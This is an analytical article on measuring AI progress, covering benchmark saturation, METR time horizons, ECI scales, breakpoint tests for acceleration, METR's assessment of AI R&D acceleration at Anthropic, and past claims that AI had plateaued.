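FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated, according to QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026). A score that starts at 5% can double only 4.3 times before it reaches 100%.

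If the capability C in the ECI's formula, σ(α × (C − D)), rises at a constant rate between the first and last scores, the score follows the path in this table. The values between the two ends are calculated, not measured.

| Date | Score | Gain since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 5% | |
| October 2025 | 18% | 13 points |
| January 2026 | 48% | 30 points |
| April 2026 | 79% | 31 points |
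| July 2026 | 94% | 15 points |
| September 2026 | 97.6% | 4 points |

Someone who followed only the score would conclude that AI sped up in late 2025 and slowed from spring 2026, although capability rose at the same pace throughout. The score would have flattened even if capability had been accelerating. Real scores also move in jumps, and the two ends of this series aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems in June 2026 and Tier 4 now has 43 problems instead of 50.

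### The longest tasks in the suite

The time horizon has no such limit, but METR can test models only on the tasks it has. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks a model can solve and some it can't, to bound the model's ability from below and above. When a model solves some of the hardest tasks, METR has no upper bound.

The estimate quickly becomes unstable as a model solves more of the long tasks. If a model's success curve puts its 80% horizon at a fifth of its 50% horizon, solving 60% of 16-hour tasks implies a 50% horizon of about 26 hours. Solving 75% implies 57 hours, and solving 85% implies 120. METR's January suite has only 31 tasks of 8 hours or longer, so about five more successes among them could double the estimate.

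Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months before. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy", and Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as solving a task. According to Ajeya Cotra's post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Opus 4.6 solved 14 long software tasks at least some of the time, but only four of them reliably.

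A task suite without enough long tasks can distort the trend in either direction. If METR plotted every model beyond its 16-hour limit for reliable estimates at "at least 16 hours", the line would go flat while the models kept improving. If it plotted the extrapolated horizons instead, the line could rise sharply as models failed fewer and fewer tasks, and a model that solved every task would have an infinite horizon.

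### Units that analysts choose

Epoch AI can keep adding harder benchmarks to the ECI, so the index need not run into a ceiling. But the scores don't determine what one point of capability means. To see why, replace each capability C with Q = e^C and each difficulty D with R = e^D. The formula for the expected score becomes

Q^α / (Q^α + R^α).

The version with Q predicts exactly the same score as the version with C for every model on every benchmark. But if C rises in a straight line, Q grows exponentially. No amount of benchmark data can show which is the true scale, and a more unusual relabelling could make the same models appear to speed up or level off.

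Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that any claim that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" needs a scale on which one extra unit always means the same improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. Benchmark scores can usually rank two models, but they can't show how much better one is. Lewis points out that for a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success at all would be transformative and a higher success rate would matter much less, so the first 1% could be worth more than the next 50%.

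Analysts can partly get around this by tying the index to a measure with natural units, usually through the rule of thumb that 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has grown by about 14 points a year since late 2024, which implies 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. That rate implies a doubling every 3.7 months.

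The rule is too rough for that difference to mean much. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, the doubling time would be 3.4 months if a doubling took 4 points instead of 5, and 5.1 months if it took 6.

### Does a longer task mean a harder one?

Human time is a good unit only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, and by a regular amount. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve:

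log odds of success = a − b × (f(log₂ t) + d)

Here the log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability of success p, a is the model's ability, t is the human time for the task, and b is a constant that all models share. The curve f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can be steep or flat but can't fall. The last term, d, allows a task to be easier or harder than others of its length.

Nguyen and Fithian compared their method with the best-performing version of METR's by predicting results on tasks they had left out of the fit. Their method did better on all 12 accuracy measures, though the margins were uncertain. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, because f is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 15-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 4-minute one. Going from a horizon of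 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A flat stretch in f can make the horizon grow faster for a while even when ability rises steadily. Suppose that steady rise doubles the horizon every 4 months where f is straight, but the stretch from 2 to 30 minutes adds only as much difficulty as one ordinary doubling. The horizon would cross that stretch in 4 months instead of nearly 16, then go back to doubling every 4 months. On a logarithmic axis, growth would seem to speed up and then slow down.

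METR's published chart mostly avoids this, though not by design. METR's method assumes a straight line, so it smooths over the flat stretch. In effect, the chart plots ability but labels it in minutes. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates and laid them over METR's horizons, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's horizons were closer to these rescaled estimates than to Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons.

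The flat stretch also can't explain the rapid growth of 2025 and 2026, because the best models had already passed it by then. Lee gives GPT-4, from March 2023, a horizon of 4 minutes and o1, from December 2024, one of 40 minutes. On corrected horizons, much of that tenfold rise required little improvement in ability. Anyone who measured progress by corrected horizons would overrate the gains of 2023 and 2024, and might miss a real speed-up afterwards.

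Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. They are more concerned about extending the method to longer tasks and other kinds of work. Human time predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks, but they cite two studies in which it predicted success poorly, one on video understanding and one on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. There is also no reason why f should stay straight beyond the 30 hours that METR's longest tasks took. If f were flat across a stretch of week-long tasks, progress there would look like a take-off, and if it were steep, progress would look like a plateau.

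### METR's longer tasks

METR added such tasks on 20 November 2026, in an update by Kinniment and colleagues whose title ends "and are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The report put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year, compared with eightfold for 4 months.

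The growth rate is probably more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for error in the human times. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

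If every human time is wrong by the same factor, that is like changing the unit, so the growth rate stays the same. Only an error that varies with task length can change the rate. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. Only METR's unpublished data could test this. There are 7.5 doublings between GPT-4's 4 minutes and Opus 4.6's 12 hours. If the long tasks should count as twice as long, there are 8.5, and the doubling time is 12% shorter than METR's method gives.

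METR also tested work that calls for judgement, with much weaker results. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored them and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models have improved at designing evaluations, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5.

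These grades rank models but don't show how far apart they are, which is the problem Lewis describes, so nobody can fit an exponential to grades like "clearly below" and "borderline above". Matt Putz, one of METR's researchers on the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

The tasks METR can measure well may also be the ones on which AI improves fastest. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. This works best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and METR's main suite also needs automatic checking. METR's exponential trend is therefore good evidence about checkable work, but it doesn't show how fast AI is improving at choosing a research direction.

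### Records of real work

AI companies have begun to publish how often AI agents succeed at tasks that their own researchers give them. *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), by the technology writer Ramez Naam, uses these records to argue that the benchmark charts are badly misleading. Naam estimates that agents have an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's horizons with the 5-point rule gives about 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario's forecast was more than 100 times too high.

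Google published figures for only one period, so the evidence on growth comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, covers January to July. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose, but over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, that rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of 2–4 hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of 4–8 hours.

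Naam raised his figure to 16 minutes, above what OpenAI's raw data would give, because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' software tools sometimes fail. The correction makes sense, because if 10% of requests are impossible, an agent that completes 80% of the others will record a success rate of only 72%. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can record 80%. A raw 80% horizon measured at a company can therefore have a hidden ceiling, as can scores on a benchmark with faulty problems. Naam says the size of the adjustment makes little difference to his conclusions.

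Much of the gap may exist because METR used people who were new to a project. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. A full tenfold difference would cut his gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to about 3-fold and 4-fold.

The rest could easily come from the tasks being tidier than real ones. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A computer can score every task, no task involves working with or competing against other agents, few limit the resources a model can use, and very few punish mistakes heavily. He concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That is a fair warning against taking the horizons literally, but unrealistic tasks can still show the growth rate if AI improves equally fast at real work.

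### Is the gap widening?

If real-work horizons are always a 33rd of benchmark horizons, they trail by about five doublings, or 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. They still grow at the same rate, so their line on a logarithmic axis is lower but just as steep. Naam accepts this and points out that even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings.

A widening gap does reduce the growth rate. If benchmark horizons grow tenfold a year while the gap doubles every year, real-work horizons grow fivefold. Growth is still exponential, but the doubling time is 5.2 months instead of 3.6. Naam believes the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

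OpenAI's figures partly support him. In March, agents succeeded on 23% of the 2–4 hour tasks, and by October they succeeded on 35% of the 4–8 hour tasks, which are twice as long. So the task length at which agents succeed about 30% of the time more than doubled in seven months, whatever curve one fits. For other success rates, how much the task length grew depends on the curve. The next table uses a straight line through the log odds of the two groups of tasks in each month, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their typical lengths.

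| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.6-fold | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

Over the same seven months, a benchmark horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow 3.8-fold. The gap therefore hardly widened at 35% success, widened by about half at 50% and tripled at 80%. Agents became much better at long tasks they had usually failed, but these lines show little gain in reliability on short ones.

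The bottom row is the least certain, because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of about 15 minutes. It also depends on how many requests are impossible. If 10% were, the October figure would double to 32 minutes. And if the lines for March and October had the same slope, as in the version of METR's method that Nguyen and Fithian used for comparison, the horizon would double every 3.5 months at every success rate and the gap wouldn't widen. Naam worked from OpenAI's monthly figures, which should give a better estimate than two points a month, but June to October is a short period for measuring a growth rate.

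OpenAI also warns, according to iXBT, that researchers may have given agents a different mix of work as the models improved. Success rates vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If monitoring and writing code to run models each made up half of the work, the overall success rate would be 52%. If the coding share then rose to three-quarters, the rate would fall to 38.5%, even though the agents had become no worse at either task.

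OpenAI's records therefore give good evidence of a large gap but only weak evidence that it is widening. A company could properly test whether the gap is widening by running each new model on the same sample of old requests, so that neither the mix of work nor the share of impossible requests changes.

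## Has AI progress already sped up?

By most measures, AI progress sped up in 2024, around the time developers began training models to reason step by step before answering. There is some evidence of a second speed-up since late 2025, but it comes mainly from one company, Anthropic, and the speed-up doesn't yet show in the industry as a whole.

Any noisy series has stretches that look steeper than the rest, so analysts need a way to tell a real upward bend from luck.

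### Testing for a bend

The simplest test begins with a single straight line,

y = a + b × t,

where y is an index score or the logarithm of a time horizon, t is the date and b is the rate of progress. The analyst then fits two lines that meet at a breakpoint τ:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ).

Before τ the last term is zero and the slope is b. After τ the slope is b + c, so a positive c means progress sped up.

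The two lines always fit at least as well as the single line, because setting c to zero turns them back into it. A closer fit is therefore no evidence of a bend by itself. Many analysts correct for this with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges for each extra parameter:

BIC = n × ln(S/n) + k × ln n.

Here n is the number of models, S is the sum of the squared misses and k is the number of parameters. A lower BIC is better. The bend adds two parameters, its date and its size. To get a lower BIC than the single line, the two lines must reduce S by at least 29% with 16 models, but only by about 9% with 100.

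Choosing the breakpoint after looking at the data also makes false alarms more likely. When the trend has no bend, a standard test of a single date fixed in advance will still find one 5% of the time. If an analyst tried ten dates and the tests were independent, at least one would give a false alarm about 40% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. BIC counts the date as a single extra parameter, which tends to understate how much freedom this search gives.

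The other problem is that errors in the scores can exaggerate a speed-up, especially when the stretch after the breakpoint is short. Suppose an index rises at a steady 15 points a year, and each score can be off by 2 points. An analyst looking for the steepest recent stretch will tend to start it at a model that scored too low and end it at one that scored too high. If the two models are four months apart, the index really rises 5 points between them but seems to rise 9. That is 27 points a year, a 1.8-fold speed-up caused entirely by the errors. If the models are two years apart, the same errors give 17 points a year, or a 1.13-fold speed-up.

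A stricter test is to fit both versions to AI models released before some date and check how well they predict later ones. If the bend was only noise, it makes the forecast worse. In the four-month example, the false slope would add 6 points of error within half a year.

### Epoch AI's test

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a test of this kind on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each measure. The table shows what each curve would mean for the time horizon.

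| Curve fitted to the logarithm of the horizon | Growth of the horizon |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Exponential |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and other models | Exponential, with a jump and a new rate |
| One line or two joined lines, whichever has the lower BIC | Exponential, with at most one bend |
| Line plus a multiple of t × ln t | Growth rate rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Growth rate rises by the same amount each year |
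| Power law with a power above 1 | Growth rate rises, slowly or quickly depending on the power |
| Exponential | Double exponential |
| Hyperbola | Reaches infinity at a finite date |

Epoch AI fitted each curve by least squares to an early part of the data, then used it to predict the rest. It then added the next observation to the early part and repeated the process until the data ran out. This method, expanding-window cross-validation, tests how well each curve would have forecast progress from successive dates. The first forecasts used data up to January 2024 for METR's horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI chose in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff, so it couldn't pick the period that gave the most striking result.

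More frequent releases could also distort the result by giving recent models more weight in a chart with one point per release. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways. One version included only models that set a record on release, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave a value for every day, using either the current record or a straight line between consecutive records. The main conclusions were the same for all four.

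Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and mathematics. On those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

The size of the speedup is less certain than its existence. Several of the accelerating curves predicted well on each measure, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. It also checked whether a different curve would predict best if it dropped single observations, or a tenth of the days at a time. It describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

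Splitting the models by type has an advantage over searching for a date, because a model's type doesn't depend on its score. But people already knew by 2026 that reasoning models had done well, so the split was not a blind guess. It also couldn't have predicted the speed-up, because there were no reasoning models to fit a curve to until OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. The test shows that the new trend held up once a few reasoning models had appeared.

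The cause is also hard to isolate. Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computing power to answer each question, and models that write out their reasoning. Epoch AI labels all of these changes together as "reasoning".

### The exception

On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests that this benchmark may reward skills that developers have not recently trained for. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, whereas much recent training has taught models to work with tools over many steps.

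But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the earlier slope is uncertain. Finding no speed-up in its data is therefore weak evidence that none happened.

The three measures that did show a speedup mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. WeirdML doesn't settle this, because a computer checks its answers too.

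### Why later starting dates give faster rates

In METR's January 2026 revision, the 50% time horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. A single increase in the growth rate can produce this pattern, even without continuous acceleration. A line fitted across the change averages the slow period and the fast one, and a later starting date leaves out more of the slow period.

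The last column of the table comes from an invented series. Its doubling time drops once, in July 2024, from 8 months to 2.6 months, and its models are evenly spread up to the end of 2025.

| Start of data | METR's doubling time | Invented series with one bend |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6.4 months | 6.4 months |
| 2023 | 4.3 months | 3.9 months |
| 2024 | 2.9 months | 2.9 months |

The match shows that the falling doubling times alone don't establish continuing acceleration, though it doesn't prove that METR's trend changed slope only once, since the numbers were chosen to fit. The latest window also contains the fewest models, so noise affects it most.

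The size of the 2024 speed-up depends on the comparison. METR's horizon has grown 2.2 times as fast since 2024 as over the whole series, which includes the fast years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses breakpoints and finds that METR's horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024 and the ECI 90% faster from April 2024. If the April date is exact, reasoning models can't explain the whole change, because o1-preview came out five months later. But Epoch AI says only that the speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and breakpoint dates are rarely precise enough to separate events a few months apart.

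### The Mythos jump

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company tracks its models with the AECI, its own version of the ECI based on both internal and public benchmarks. Mythos scored far above the trend line for earlier Claude models. Anthropic estimated the speed-up by splitting the trend line at different models.

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
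|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28-fold |

The two estimates differ mainly in how long Anthropic is assumed to have taken to make the same gain. In both, the second line rises by about 11 points by the time of Mythos. That rise takes almost four and a half months if the line starts at Opus 4.5, but only two if it starts at Opus 4.6. With the later start, the new rate depends almost entirely on Mythos, which makes this estimate the most extreme case of the short-stretch problem. Anthropic cautioned that it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue.

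The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and showed no clear sign of faster progress. It scored 1 point above the trend for models up to Opus 4.6, which is within the error bars. Mythos was 5.8 points above the same trend, or about five months ahead. But Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos, so its score is weak evidence about how fast Anthropic's best models were improving.

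In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought that Mythos was most likely either a fluke or the product of an unusually large increase in training compute. Such an increase would bring forward later gains, and a company couldn't repeat it every few months. He also noted that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, so a jump above its own trend may only have brought it level with the industry. When outside analysts converted the Mythos score to Epoch AI's public scale, it was close to the industry's trend.

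One of the checks Todd proposed used METR's time horizons, which had closely tracked Anthropic's index. If that continued, Mythos would have an 80% horizon of about 6 hours. In May, METR estimated it at 3 hours 6 minutes, about half that. This suggests a smaller jump on METR's tasks than on Anthropic's index, although a factor of two is within METR's usual error.

Only later models could show whether Mythos was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. If the old trend was 15 points a year, a one-off jump of 6 points would leave later models 6 points above the old trend line. A doubled growth rate would put them 15 points above it after one year and 30 after two.

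### METR's investigation at Anthropic

By autumn, Anthropic had the later models but hadn't released all of them. It let METR's staff examine internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that the company's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

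METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but didn't try the models themselves. They also saw internal forecasts and records of training compute, and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for the work, which required the equivalent of two and a half full-time people.

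Three of those models matter most. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR knew them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that they finished training between July and October. Anthropic had already reported a 1.7-fold speed-up in Claude Haiku 5.5's system card, the technical document published with the model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes new models Anthropic hadn't released.

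The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could still be read as showing a one-time jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR considered a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump once it had added those models.

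The new estimate is also close to the 1.86-fold speed-up that Anthropic got in April when it broke its trend line at Opus 4.5, and far from the 4.28-fold speed-up it got from a later breakpoint. Half a year of extra models therefore supported the estimate from the earlier breakpoint, which used a longer stretch of data.

Comparing unreleased models with released ones requires consistent dates. If an analyst dated older models by public release but new ones by internal availability, the new ones would seem to arrive early. With a typical delay of two months and a trend of 15 points a year, this would add 2.5 points to their lead over the trend. Brinsa notes that METR had the dates when models became available to most Anthropic employees, which can put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

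### How certain is the doubling?

METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, but most concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times. They based this judgement on benchmark scores and other evidence. METR had previously thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research usually gets harder as it advances and depends on growing computing power.

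The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only errors in the models' scores. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and that most of the alternative distributions fit the data about equally well. Like the ECI, the AECI has no natural unit, so no one can tell from benchmark scores alone which assumption is right. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearly saturated.

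The result applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. METR also said its estimate could be too low, because some of Anthropic's growth rates had risen further in recent months and the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects on real work.

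Catching up could explain part of the doubling. Suppose the industry's best score rises by 15 points a year, and a company that starts 10 points behind catches up within a year. The company's best score rises by 25 points, 1.7 times the industry's gain, even though the industry hasn't sped up. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, which would make its later progress look faster by comparison.

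When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, making the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so comparing it with them could hide some of its real improvement. Only the first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling, and the published figures don't show which is right.

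Outsiders can't check much of the rest, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR wrote that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The redacted evidence is especially relevant to what caused the speed-up, which METR attributes mostly to Anthropic's own use of AI.

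### What Anthropic has said about its pace

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is reached when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In August the company said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version made this claim with less certainty. Brinsa writes that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

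METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, so the data could hardly show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

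On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic wrote that it didn't think this model had met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Because the filing is partly a forecast, it shouldn't count as a second measurement confirming METR's. McCandlish had promised a fuller report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

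### The industry as a whole

The public ECI shows much less change. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That is slightly above Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, but errors in the two scores could explain the difference.

A doubling across the industry would have been visible by then. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, shortly after the date from which METR measures Anthropic's speed-up. By the release of Astra, the best score had reached 167. It would have reached 165 at 14 points a year, and 175 at 1.9 times that rate.

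The error bars on Gemini 3 Pro run from about 151.5 to 158.4. Depending on its true score, the frontier then grew by 11 to 20 points a year, or 0.8 to 1.4 times Epoch AI's rate. That range excludes a doubling but includes both no change and the 1.4-fold speed-up that METR found with all developers' models. Uncertainty about Astra's score widens the range further. METR's time horizons don't show a second bend either. The doubling time reported after its November update, about 3.6 months, is no shorter than the 2.9 months it found in January for models since 2024.

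The public index could still be missing a recent speed-up because it includes only models that outsiders can test. The models that raised METR's estimate for Anthropic from 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold were still internal. If they or their successors are released, their ECI scores will show whether Anthropic has made the whole frontier advance faster or has mostly caught up with it.

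## How can a forecaster tell a pause from a plateau?

Commentators have declared a plateau in AI at least twice since 2024, and both times the best models kept improving at the usual rate or faster. The commentators had noticed a real flat or disappointing stretch, but such a stretch can have several causes, and most of them look the same for months on a chart of public models.

### Larger models disappoint, late 2024

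In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that three leading developers were getting diminishing returns from larger models. According to the report, which NDTV reprinted, OpenAI had finished the first round of training for a very large model, code-named Orion, that September. Orion missed the company's targets, and people familiar with it considered it a smaller improvement than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5. Google's next Gemini model had also fallen short of expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than its predecessor, but by less than it should have been, given its size and cost.

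The same week, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*). Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns the patterns of language from a vast amount of unlabelled data. Some coverage extended the claim to the whole field. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* opened by suggesting that language model development "seems to have hit a ceiling".

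The narrower claim was probably right at the time. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, offered the model as a stopgap until GPT-5. But Hu and Tong also described developers turning instead to models such as OpenAI's o1, which used more computing power while answering a question. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, said that letting a poker program work on a hand for 20 seconds had helped it as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer.

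The ECI wasn't available in 2024, but Epoch AI has since scored the models of that period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the record at 130 in June 2024, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147. So while one method had stalled, the field as a whole sped up to 17 points in ten months, well above the 14 points a year that Epoch AI now gives as the trend.

### GPT-5, August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users were disappointed. Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* describes a petition by more than 4,000 of them to bring back an older model, GPT-4o. The Edinburgh researcher Michael Rovatsos wrote in The Conversation (2025) that the release might mark the end of ever more complicated models.

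Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, argued in *GPT-5* that people had seen GPT-3 and GPT-4 as radical advances, but that GPT-5 was only an incremental one. It was barely better than xAI's month-old Grok 4, and did worse on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, scoring 9.9% to Grok 4's 16%. He blamed a weakness he had been describing since 1998, that neural networks do badly on problems that differ too much from their training data. By hitting a wall he meant "real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others", so he wasn't predicting that every measure would go flat. He argued that scaling alone would not produce AGI, and that developers should combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning and explicit models of the world.

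GPT-5 was an ordinary step forward on both measures. It scored 150 on the ECI, about 3 points more than Grok 4. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 137 minutes, on or slightly above the long-run trend.

Part of the disappointment came from comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4. On METR's revised scale, the time horizon had grown from 3.5 minutes to 214, nearly six doublings, but users had already received most of that growth through models released in between. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, thought that o1 and o3 had been the shocks between the two. Many users also weren't getting the best version of GPT-5, because OpenAI's software chose the version automatically unless they paid to choose it themselves. Ethan Mollick, quoted by Willison (2025), pointed out that GPT-5 topped Artificial Analysis's ranking of AI models on its high reasoning setting, but came below the older GPT-4.1 on its minimal one.

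When Ryan Greenblatt wrote a post for Redwood Research (2025), METR's 50% horizon was still short of the 8 hours he had thought it might plausibly reach by then. It had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. He had considered a bigger jump possible, and a single bump from o3 might explain the faster pace. He cut his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He also thought the year's results made it less likely that AI had reached the top of an S-curve soon after GPT-4. GPT-5 prompted the post, but he said most of his update came from 2025 as a whole.

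Greenblatt expected the horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years. The table compares that forecast, starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, with METR's later estimates.

| Model | Greenblatt's rate | If GPT-5 had been the plateau | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.6 hours | 3.6 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 7.5 hours | 3.6 hours | about 12 hours |
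| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 9.6 hours | 3.6 hours | at least 16 hours |

His forecast was probably too slow, but it was much closer than a plateau.

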